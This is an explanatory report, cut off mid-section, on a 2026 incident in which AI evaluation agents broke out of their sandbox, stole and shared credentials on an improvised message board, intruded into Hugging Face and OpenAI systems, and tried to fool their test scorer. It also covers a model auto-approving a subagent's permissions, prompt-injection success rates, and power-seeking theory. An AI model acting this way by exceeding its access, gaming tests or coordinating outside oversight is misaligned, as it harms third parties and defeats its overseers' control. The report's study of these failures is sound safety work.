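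Also on 9 July, an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions found an application that one of Modal's customers was hosting. This was the open service that Modal's technology chief later described. It ran CyberGym, a related cybersecurity test, and the agent looked there for an earlier run that had already solved its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agent found nothing helpful, but it had taken control of the customer's container and could launch later attacks from there.

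It is unclear whether the agent needed a credential for this. OpenAI's technical report says the application required no authentication, but Willison's notes on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference mention a weak API key.

Agents used a publicly exposed credential to enter an account at Organization 1, OpenAI's name for a company that hosts software files. They had the credential by 9 July and used the account until 13 July to store responses from online services, more credentials, and files for their attacks.

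On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that they gave both read and write access, then shared them on a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory. METR reports that agents were also trying to open their own Hugging Face accounts that day, but OpenAI told METR it had not seen any attempt succeed. With the exposed credentials, the agents did not need their own accounts.

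Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to exploit a flaw in that processing. The dataset caused a worker, one of the processes that handle datasets, to return the contents of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production environment.

The agents could not run commands on Hugging Face's machines until that afternoon, when they exploited a different flaw in the same processing system. The first command succeeded at 17:24, according to an agent's reasoning quoted by OpenAI.

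### From one worker to several clusters in under 13 hours

An agent then installed a small control program that let agents send further commands to Hugging Face's workers. By the end, agents had run code on 41 of the workers.

A worker has its own credentials to identify itself to the company's other systems, and code running on the worker can read them. Agents used this access to obtain root, meaning full control, on at least one production machine. Shortly before midnight, an agent also used a worker's token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines that a program called Kubernetes runs as single systems.

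The agent used that secret to list about 54 destinations and obtain what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent, read-only access to a cluster's inventory. Early on 12 July, agents showed that they could also make changes when one started a container with extensive control over its host machine in a connected cluster and another started a container in a second cluster. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

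Some credentials did not widen the agents' access. A GPT-5.6 agent took temporary credentials from another worker, but they let it read only information about that worker and its machine. Hugging Face's systems refused the agent's requests for wider lists and stored secrets. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents still got into one secret that contained 136 keys. Because so many agents were trying, a few credentials with wide permissions were enough to widen their access.

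Between 11 and 13 July, agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, several public clouds, its code repositories and its internal messaging platform. They used the network credentials to connect the container on Modal to the private network, which got them past the network barriers around Hugging Face's code. They downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents also obtained secret material that Hugging Face used to sign tokens. On 12 July, an agent working from the container on Modal used it to forge a token and download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account.

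On 13 July, agents used a recovered key to modify a private code repository and submit a draft change. This triggered an automated job, which sent a signal over the network. OpenAI says nobody merged the change or deployed it to production. METR notes that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the same day.

### The access to OpenAI's own cloud on 19 July

The agents also attacked OpenAI, which treats these events as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. On 13 July, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to obtain the signing key for its administrator tokens.

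Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model in another evaluation run found signing-key material and token-forging code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They forged a new administrator token and later became administrators of an OpenAI cloud cluster that supported virtual machines for research. According to Willison's notes, the agents spread through OpenAI's systems partly because service accounts (accounts for programs) had more permissions than they needed.

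The agents gained access to tokens for three more services. One stored secrets, one managed cloud identities and permissions, and one built and tested software automatically. With these credentials, agents created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud. A load balancer distributes incoming traffic among the machines behind it. OpenAI says this potentially exposed a limited part of its internal research infrastructure to internet traffic.

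The load balancers were the clearest case in the incident of agents creating new cloud resources with credentials nobody had given them. Load balancers move traffic and cannot run a model, so the agents gained network infrastructure rather than GPUs. OpenAI did not say in its description of the event whether the same credentials would have let them rent GPU machines.

METR's investigation did not cover the events of 19 July, so the published account of them comes from OpenAI. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data. Its responders later removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six sets of containers that the agents had created.

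### Which steps needed a credential, and what they gave the agents

The table covers the main steps in both companies' systems.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it required | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Setting up a proxy on Hugging Face | Exposed user token | A place to run a small program |
| 26 June | Taking over OpenAI's Artifactory | Shared login and a flaw | Administrative power |
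| 8–9 July | Leaving the sandbox | Flaws | Internet access |
| 9 July | Taking over a customer's container on Modal | A flaw, and possibly a weak API key | A place to run code and relay traffic |
| 9–13 July | Using an Organization 1 account | Exposed credential | Storage |
| 11 July | Reading a worker's files | Exposed user credential and a flaw | Production credentials |
| 11 July | Running commands on workers | Exposed user credential and a flaw | A place to run code |
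| 11–12 July | Moving from workers into clusters | Credentials taken from workers | Administrative power |
| 11–13 July | Joining Hugging Face's private network | Stolen network credentials | Network access and data |
| 12 July | Downloading a file from a user's account | Stolen signing material | Data |
| 13 July | Taking Artifactory's signing key | A flaw, with files staged in the Organization 1 account | Administrative power |
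| 19 July | Entering OpenAI's cloud | Forged token and wide permissions | Administrative power and network services |

Flaws mattered most where the agents had to cross a boundary meant to stop them, such as the edge of the sandbox or the point where Hugging Face processes strangers' files. After that, as SANS argued, credentials mattered most because those from one system gave the agents access to the next.

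The 14 user credentials were valuable mainly because Hugging Face's processing system had flaws. By themselves, the credentials opened only their owners' accounts, but they also let agents upload the datasets that exploited those flaws. A free account might have worked just as well for that if the agents had managed to open one. If Hugging Face had fixed the flaws first, the same credentials would probably have led to a much smaller incident.

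The storage was probably the easiest thing for the agents to replace. They also used public websites for sharing text, capturing requests and taking screenshots of web pages, and OpenAI (2026) says they did so without breaking into those services or any accounts on them. Administrative privileges were far harder to get, and they gave the agents access to many machines and more credentials.

The agents took less data than this level of access might suggest. According to a Hugging Face summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read operational records of searches on the dataset server. The agents were looking for help with their tests, so the small amount of data may reflect what they wanted more than what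 they could have reached.

### Effects on third parties

The incident affected Hugging Face most. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began a wider precautionary replacement of its secrets. It reported the incident to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. It found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software packages were clean.

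Agents made some private data less secure by copying it into public datasets. One took a private 16 MB CyberGym archive and put an encrypted copy in a public Hugging Face dataset. A GPT-5.6 agent copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI does not say in its account of these copies whether any outsider downloaded them.

OpenAI reported in a July update that its models had used publicly exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts belonging to other people, on four outside services. The models used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage. They only read from the remaining two, which played no part in compromising Hugging Face. OpenAI also found a few accounts that models had accessed during other evaluations.

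Modal said the agents had not compromised its platform or the isolation between its customers. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of the one account. JFrog had to fix several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI had reported.

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that, as of September, it still considered the incident the most severe activity of its kind by its models. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, which he calls another experiment that escaped the lab.

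### Where the companies' accounts differ

In its first account, published on 16 July before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, Hugging Face said that the attacker had used two ways of running code on its workers. The later summary that Schneier quotes describes one of these as a way of reading files instead, as does OpenAI. This correction means that the agents took production credentials before they could run any commands on Hugging Face's machines.

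The companies also describe the access to clusters differently. Hugging Face's July disclosure says the attacker moved into several internal clusters. HiddenLayer, a security company, describes this as full administrator access to multiple clusters. OpenAI's technical report does not support a gain that large. Its more detailed account describes administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a high-privilege container in another, though elsewhere OpenAI uses broader wording that covers several clusters.

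The dates also differ. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, whereas OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 to 13 July. This is most likely because Hugging Face recovered logs from the container on Modal, so its reconstruction includes preparations made outside its own network.

It is also unclear how the four accounts OpenAI described relate to the container on Modal. OpenAI said in July that the agents had used one of the accounts as a relay, which is also how they used the container. But it said that they had entered all four accounts with exposed credentials, while its August report says that the application on Modal needed no authentication. The relay account may have been unrelated to the container, or OpenAI may have revised its description.

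### Did the agents copy weights or start a model?

OpenAI's account of the intrusion, the attack on its own infrastructure and its initial response does not mention agents copying any model's weights or starting a model on a machine they had broken into. Hugging Face's disclosure and the summary of its later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), do not mention either. The summary adds that the attack did not affect any customer-facing models.

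These passages do not explicitly rule out that a frontier model's weights were copied. But they describe far smaller thefts in detail, down to individual files and ten rows of a dataset, so it would be surprising if they left out a theft that significant.

The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's workers to collect data and credentials, and used the container on Modal to run code and relay requests. The companies' accounts do not give the machines' computing capacity, so the number 41 is a poor measure of how much compute the agents gained. The control program on the workers could carry out instructions, but agents running in OpenAI's evaluations still had to write them.

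The attack still depended on those runs. METR found that a large share of them ended at the same time around the start of 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. Every central coordinator it had identified was gone by that morning. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because the agents had found little that helped them with their tests. Other agents continued until 13 July, but METR does not report any of the coordinators resuming work from a machine outside OpenAI.

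## What happens when agents share or inherit credentials?

Two credentials can together give access that neither gives alone. Hugging Face kept its private code repositories behind an internal network, so a stolen repository key was of little use from outside, and a network key alone probably didn't give permission to read the code. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents took control of a customer's container on Modal on 9 July, then found a repository key and a network key within an hour of each other on the evening of 11 July. Late on 12 July they connected the container to the network, and about two hours later they downloaded the code.

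When agents can pass credentials to one another, each can use whatever any of them has found. A review that checks each agent's permissions separately will miss this shared access. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can combine credentials and permissions into attack paths that are not apparent when defenders assess each weakness on its own.

### One login for many agents

Before OpenAI's agents stole any credentials, they were already sharing a login for the internal package store, which many research workloads used by design. Sharing a login is convenient because the operator doesn't have to issue and track thousands of separate ones. But the login doesn't identify which agent made a request, and the operator can't revoke one agent's access without revoking access for all of them.

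The store also gave agents in separate sandboxes a shared place to write. On 12 May, an agent that needed a protein database file left a note there asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board.

When OpenAI rebuilt the store after the outage in early July, it removed the shared login and erased the board. But agents still shared the store, and within three days they had a new board, this time writing their messages as folder names. METR explains that they needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that the store's software was not designed to keep its users' activity apart.

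The agents may also have known what to look for. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of them trained during the weeks when the first board existed. Erasing the board would not have removed anything the model had learned from it.

### How credentials spread on the message board

The board that agents used most in the attack on Hugging Face began late on 8 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never took part.

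Agents posted credentials on the board as they found them. On 9 July they posted an API key for the CyberGym application on Modal, which is consistent with the weak key described in Willison's notes. They posted the 14 Hugging Face user credentials on 10 July. The next morning, they posted production credentials from a Hugging Face worker, 26 minutes after an agent first extracted them.

An agent in a separate run then used one of the posted production credentials to obtain cloud storage credentials, and reported on the board that they worked. A GPT-5.6 agent used another posted credential to read ten protected rows of a dataset. It did not have to break into a worker itself because other agents had already done so.

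The prospect of access also helped draw agents into the attack. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 66 showed an interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 97 wanted information about how their tests were scored. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, so the numbers are rough.

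Some agents treated the board as the authority on what they could do with a credential. Agents had developed a convention of posting "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop an action. One agent that had gained credentials for a cloud service reasoned that it was free to find out what they gave access to because nobody on the board had posted a hold, and the credentials' owner had no say in this. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none in which it did.

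The board also let work outlast the agent that did it. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that started it sent its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, the successor sent about 10% of the work assignments on the board.

Copying a credential does not protect it from revocation. When Hugging Face revoked its stolen keys on 13 July, every copy stopped working at once. One of the remaining agents posted on the board that a token was now invalid.

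### Why revoking tokens would not have prevented the events of 19 July

Revocation would have done much less against the signing key that agents took from OpenAI's package store on 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had left the encrypted key in the store's files, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. On 19 July, the agents running on a different model needed only these to regain administrator access.

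Revoking every administrator token on 18 July would not have helped, because the forged token did not exist yet. OpenAI notes that agents that could make new tokens did not need persistent access to the system.

Revoking the agents' own logins would not have kept them from the signing key either, because the files were in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. Deleting the files would have helped only if no agent had kept a copy elsewhere, and OpenAI later found that agents had also sent the key to an outside site. OpenAI would have had to replace the key.

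Routine replacement of credentials would probably have come too late. Under the 30-day schedule Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend for large cloud providers, a replacement has about a one-in-five chance of falling within any given six days. Under the yearly schedule they allow for an organisation's own system, the chance is below 2%. So somebody has to notice the theft, and OpenAI worked out what had happened only after an alert on 19 July.

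The earlier agents may not have planned this. They may have saved the files for their own use, but anyone who finds a saved key can use it.

### The confused deputy problem

A party can also benefit from a credential without holding it. In the confused deputy problem, a party gets a program to use permissions that the program has and the party lacks. Suppose a hotel guest whose card opens only room 412 tells a housekeeper that she left her bag in room 512, and the housekeeper opens the door with a master card. The lock has worked correctly and the guest hasn't stolen a card, but she is now in someone else's room.

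In two steps of the OpenAI incident, agents exploited access that other systems had. The agents had no direct internet access, but the package store did, and they got it to fetch web pages for them. Hugging Face's worker was authorized to read its own secrets, and an agent's dataset caused it to disclose them to an outsider.

If an AI agent is logged in to its user's email and code repository, anyone who can put text in front of it can try to make it act in those accounts. This is a confused deputy attack. The attacker needs no credential, and the service receives a valid request from the user's own agent. The agent that revealed METR's key gave the credential away, but a confused deputy attack can work without exposing any credential. Storing credentials outside the agent's sandbox therefore prevents theft but not this kind of misuse.

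Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often attacks using planted instructions succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, tried 1,804 such instructions, meant to make an agent do things like leak private data, destroy data or make payments. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate with 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

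The rates were much higher when the attacker could adapt. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios and tested it on the same 40. The program succeeded in 57% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 13% when Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects incoming text before the model acts on it. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers seldom know their target so well or get 200 attempts at each scenario.

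All the successful attacks in the version without the added safeguard went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter sends some of Fable's requests to that model, which answered about 64% of them in this test. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A session that keeps its permissions when the model changes is only as hard to misuse as the weakest model that may answer in it.

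Agents can also act as confused deputies for one another. The OpenAI agents' board had no logins, so any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted as another and triggered an action on a machine. Agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, in effect issuing their own credentials. METR counted 19 agents that had posted public keys, and 429 signed messages, by the end of that day. But signatures help only if recipients check them, and METR found an agent that seemed to act on a signed message without doing so. Even a checked signature would have shown only which agent sent the message, not that a human had approved the request.

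### What rights does a subagent get?

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. In the simplest arrangement, it inherits all of its parent's permissions. A subagent that only has to summarise a web page may then also be able to delete a database, and an attacker could plant an instruction in that page telling it to do so. Giving each subagent only the permissions its task requires would limit the damage, but the parent agent often has to decide which permissions those are.

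The problem is worse if a subagent can have more rights than its parent, because the parent can then get around its own limits by delegating. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, except that the parent has also created the deputy.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports rare cases in which the model started subagents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. In one case, the harness blocked an earlier version of the model from starting an agent with its permission checks turned off. The model then started one with the normal checks and wrote a script that automatically approved the new agent's permission request. The harness treated a keypress as proof that a person had agreed, so the keypress worked as a credential that the model could produce itself.

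Anthropic's monitoring found such permission escalation in less than 0.01% of completions. Most completions do not start a subagent, so the share of subagents with more permission than the user intended could be much higher. If one completion in 100 started a subagent, a rate just under 0.01% of completions would mean almost 1% of subagents. The card does not give the number of subagents started, which is needed to calculate the actual share.

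The problem persisted into September. Anthropic reports very rare cases of Mythos 5.1 starting subagents with permission checks disabled, again in at most 0.01% of monitored completions. It says the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic also acknowledges that its automated behavioural audit, a separate set of simulated tests, has relatively little coverage of situations with several agents.

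### How much did sharing add?

OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and does not consider communication between agents inherently a problem. It objects to the improvised channel, where agents on unrelated tasks shared things they were never meant to have. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

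The agents sometimes restrained one another. One found email credentials in the container on Modal and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but it asked the board first. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. However, METR found that ethical concerns only rarely changed what agents did, and the agent that objected had itself found the 14 Hugging Face credentials.

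An agent can also do serious harm on its own. In each of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, a single instance got into real companies' systems. Even at Hugging Face, one agent took the two steps that made the intrusion possible. According to METR, the agent that found the 14 user credentials on 10 July was also the first to get a worker to reveal its secrets, the next morning. It had probably started looking for credentials because of a request on the board, but it did not need a credential from another agent to get that far.

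The board mattered more afterward. Within hours, hundreds of agents had switched to the attack, and a different agent was the first to run commands on a worker. METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since the agents also duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and never found the general method they wanted for fooling the scorer.

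Nor is the habit confined to OpenAI's models. METR notes that improvised message boards have also turned up in incidents involving other companies' agents.

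## Why would an agent seek more compute or access than it was given?

OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in July 2026 while trying to pass a test, and Anthropic's used them while trying to finish an exercise. One explanation, which predates language models, is that compute and access help with almost any goal, so an agent that is good at pursuing goals will tend to seek them. The other is that if developers reward a model in training for finishing tasks but don't check how it finished them, the model learns to use whatever works, including other people's credentials.

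### The argument that almost any goal calls for resources

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, and turns the whole planet into computers to do it. The agent wants the computers only because more computing raises its chance of finding a proof.

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers took steps against it. Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of this idea, now called instrumental convergence, in 2012. His first premise is that some things raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. The second, which often goes unstated, is that intelligent agents tend to do what raises that chance. He concludes that many intelligent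 agents will probably pursue the same few things, whatever else they want.

Compute and access are useful for many different goals. An API key can give an agent the compute for more attempts at a problem, and an administrator's token can let it open files that might contain the answer. Both are as useful to an agent looking for a cancer drug as to one trying to win at chess.

In 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares put the argument into a simple mathematical model, in which the world is divided into regions and an agent cares about only some of them. Such an agent generally takes resources from the regions it doesn't care about and uses them in the regions it does, as long as they are worth more than the resources it uses up in taking them. If an agent gives no weight to a stranger's interests, the stranger's cloud account is one of the regions it doesn't care about.

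### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known mathematical result. It uses a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. It assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other way of acting would collect more reward.

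Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is a state it can never leave, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutting down is then worth 1/2 per step on average. The room is worth 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state *s* in this spirit, as the average of what it could achieve from there across many possible reward functions:

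POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for being in *s* at the start, because the agent has no control over it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Each extra option adds power, but less than the one before. A room with nine freely available states would have a power of 9/10.

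The theorem does not need random rewards. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for the best state in the room makes staying on the best choice. Every reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with one that favours staying on, so at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour staying on as favour shutdown. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthens the result for a slightly larger example, in which avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements. Roughly, the agent in that example can settle in four places, and the highest of the four rewards falls on shutdown in only a quarter of the rearrangements.

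This proof is about keeping options open and does not extend to credential theft. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also give an example in which, for most reward functions, the agent does better by not seeking power because it can reach its goal more directly. Trained models are rarely optimal and seldom see the full state of the world. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards with some care.

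### When does taking a credential pay?

The argument is easier to test if it is written as a choice. For an agent that weighs costs and benefits, taking a credential pays when

Δp × V > C + q × L + W

The left side is the gain, which is the added chance of success (Δp) times the value of success (V). On the right, C is the effort of getting and using the credential, q is the chance of being caught, and L is what the agent would lose if caught. W is the weight the agent gives to having permission, apart from the risk of being caught.

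In this invented example, an agent gets 100 points for success, and a stolen key would raise its chance of success from 20% to 60%, an expected gain of 40 points. The effort deducts 5 points, and a 10% chance of losing 50 points brings the expected loss to 10. The agent takes the key if it gives no weight to permission, but leaves it if it counts acting without permission as a further loss of 35 points, because the total loss of 45 is then larger than the gain.

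On an easy task, where the key would raise the chance of success only from 90% to 95%, neither agent takes it for a gain of 5 points. If the task is impossible without the key, and the key raises the chance of success to 60%, the gain is 60 points and even the agent that cares about permission takes it. A fixed weight on permission can therefore look adequate on ordinary tasks and fail on a blocked one. An agent that treated permission as a requirement, rather than something to weigh against success, would never take the key without it.

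The inequality also applies to agents that have little left to lose. If an agent expects to fail anyway, it loses nothing by being disqualified, so L falls to zero. This happened in July, when many of OpenAI's agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them because they had already seen their answer in an illegitimate way. The agents called those in this position "poisoned". According to METR, agents planning risky experiments recruited others that were poisoned or had almost used up their budgets. One recruiter argued that a poisoned agent would lose no scoring value, while the information could save hundreds of others.

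One agent in the incident came close to doing this calculation, although language models don't necessarily make decisions that way. It estimated that tampering with the scoring process in a particular way would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% of failing its task, so it dropped the idea. In the reasoning that METR quotes, the agent considers only its chances of passing, so it might have gone ahead if it had estimated the odds differently.

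### Useful is not the same as pursued

Philosophers have disputed the step from "this would help the agent" to "the agent will pursue it". Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, so his W in the inequality is large. Showing that a credential would be useful to an agent does not establish how large its W is.

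Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger claim, that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point and compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the people in other states.

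These points are much stronger evidence against a takeover than against the theft of an API key. To take a key, an agent only has to give somewhat too little weight to the permission of the key's owner, and Thorstad accepts that some misaligned goals will probably arise in training and escape detection. He expects language models to avoid the worst errors because they understand morality. When he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That evidence is limited because a model can know that something is wrong and still do it. In the July incident, many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway.

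Thorstad also objects to using Turner and colleagues' theorem to predict behaviour. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it only counts sheep. The same counting argument would imply that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is right, developers could easily fix the problem by adding such states. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. He adds that most rearrangements of his own values would have him rob old ladies, but that doesn't mean he helps them across the street by luck.

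The best reply is that developers train agents to finish tasks, and access is often useful for that, so the concern about credentials doesn't depend on counting reward functions. The theorem was meant to cover agents whose goals are unknown. We know more about present-day agents, including what they do when a tool fails.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studies the case where an agent's goals are unknown by asking what it would tend to do if its desires were selected at random. He finds that rationality alone creates some biases, including towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. Two biases conflict when the agent could seek power. It is biased towards early actions that open up more choices later, because they are part of more possible plans, but against plans with many later choices, because they are less predictable. Gallow says he has no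 idea which bias will be stronger in a particular decision.

A stolen credential gives an agent new options, but the owner may revoke it at any time and someone may investigate. Cappelen and colleagues point out that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of an AI system's goals. An agent halfway through a task that its sandbox has made impossible has a specific desire and obstacle, so its choice may be much easier to predict than that of an agent with random desires.

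Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may be of little use for predicting what agents will do. Without knowing an agent's goals, one can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. An account with eight GPUs is more useful than a password to a company's private code if the agent wants to run a model, but less useful if it wants to read that code. Knowing that an agent will seek power is therefore not enough to predict which of the two it will take.

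We can rank some credentials without knowing an agent's goal. For example, a signing key gives its holder at least as many options as any single token it can sign. But the risk of getting caught may still make the token the better choice. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and the agents in the known cases are far from having such a chance.

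### What training rewards

The rival explanation is that reinforcement learning can train agents to use access they were not given. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If an attempt succeeds because the agent used access it was not supposed to have, and the grader checks only the result, training reinforces the use of such access, even if the model never works out that access is useful in general.

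OpenAI found examples of this when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it direct access to the hidden library, copied the answer exactly, and received a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had far more control over the machine than intended, used this to give itself full administrative rights, changed the time, and was also rewarded.

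In the second case, the agent escalated its privileges just to change a time stamp. It could not do the task with the tools provided, and the extra access made it possible. OpenAI says that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. It also says it cannot guarantee that every problem in a large training run has a legitimate solution. In a case from 8 May, a spreadsheet task referred to online files that the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get them by breaking through the internal package store.

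The rate of cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, OpenAI also measured a rise in the rate of unauthorised probing of infrastructure. Most of the cheating was mild, such as looking up an answer on a public website or in a project's version history. OpenAI notes that users sometimes want a shortcut, which makes it hard to set a rule that training could enforce.

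The rate could also rise because training makes a model better at planning. A more capable model could work out for itself that access is useful and would then seek it more often. But the two examples show that training did reward seeking access, which makes the simpler explanation credible.

Training can also make an agent pursue a means to its goal out of habit. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks a language model with broad training is unlikely to make such a crude mistake, and he may be right. But an agent that has often earned rewards by finding credentials might keep collecting them after they stop being useful.

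### Impossible tasks and long runs

The agents in the July incident were working on tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark. For 198 of its 898 tasks, no model had produced a correct answer across many attempts at OpenAI. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved.

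This strongly suggests that agents broke out mainly because they were stuck. If they had been gathering access for its own sake, agents with solvable tasks should have taken part far more often than they did. The evidence is not conclusive, because an agent that solved its task quickly had less time to come across the board.

The number of tasks that were really impossible is uncertain. The benchmark paper estimates that 30% to 40% of them, or about 270 to 360, cannot be solved by exploiting the intended weakness. That is more than the 198 that no model solved, perhaps because a model can reach the right answer to an "impossible" task another way. Some of the 198 may also be possible but very hard.

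Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board. OpenAI had set a range of reasoning limits, some far above what its customers can use. It had also trained the main model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. But a longer run also gives an agent more chances to find a way out, so the pattern doesn't show that long reasoning changes what an agent wants.

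### What the agents said they wanted

The instructions for ExploitGym made clear that an agent had to use one specified weakness and would fail if it used another method. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended. It found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

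Some agents showed restraint, though this was rare. One saw that another agent was uploading malicious datasets and refused to take part. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It didn't use the key because of the ethical risk, but it went on using other stolen credentials.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR thinks this was a secondary motive for most of them. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to reconstruct the secret answer, or flag, for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had found the flag in the intended way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

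METR roughly classified the main motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' runs. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents at all.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up the transcript-reading scorer that the agents feared, so any agent could have passed by submitting its reconstructed flag. The agents sought credentials in order to pass their test, and they attacked another company because they were wrong about how that test would be scored.

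Some of the evidence fits this less well. METR says that agents often had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help, and hoped to find something interesting to share. Some reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to their peers. This resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because the agents wanted access before they knew how they would use it. Several also risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, which a model trained only to maximise its own score should not do. OpenAI explains this as a habit carried over from training with its official collaboration tool. METR heard a similar suggestion from a researcher but did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

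### Biased reasoning and recklessness

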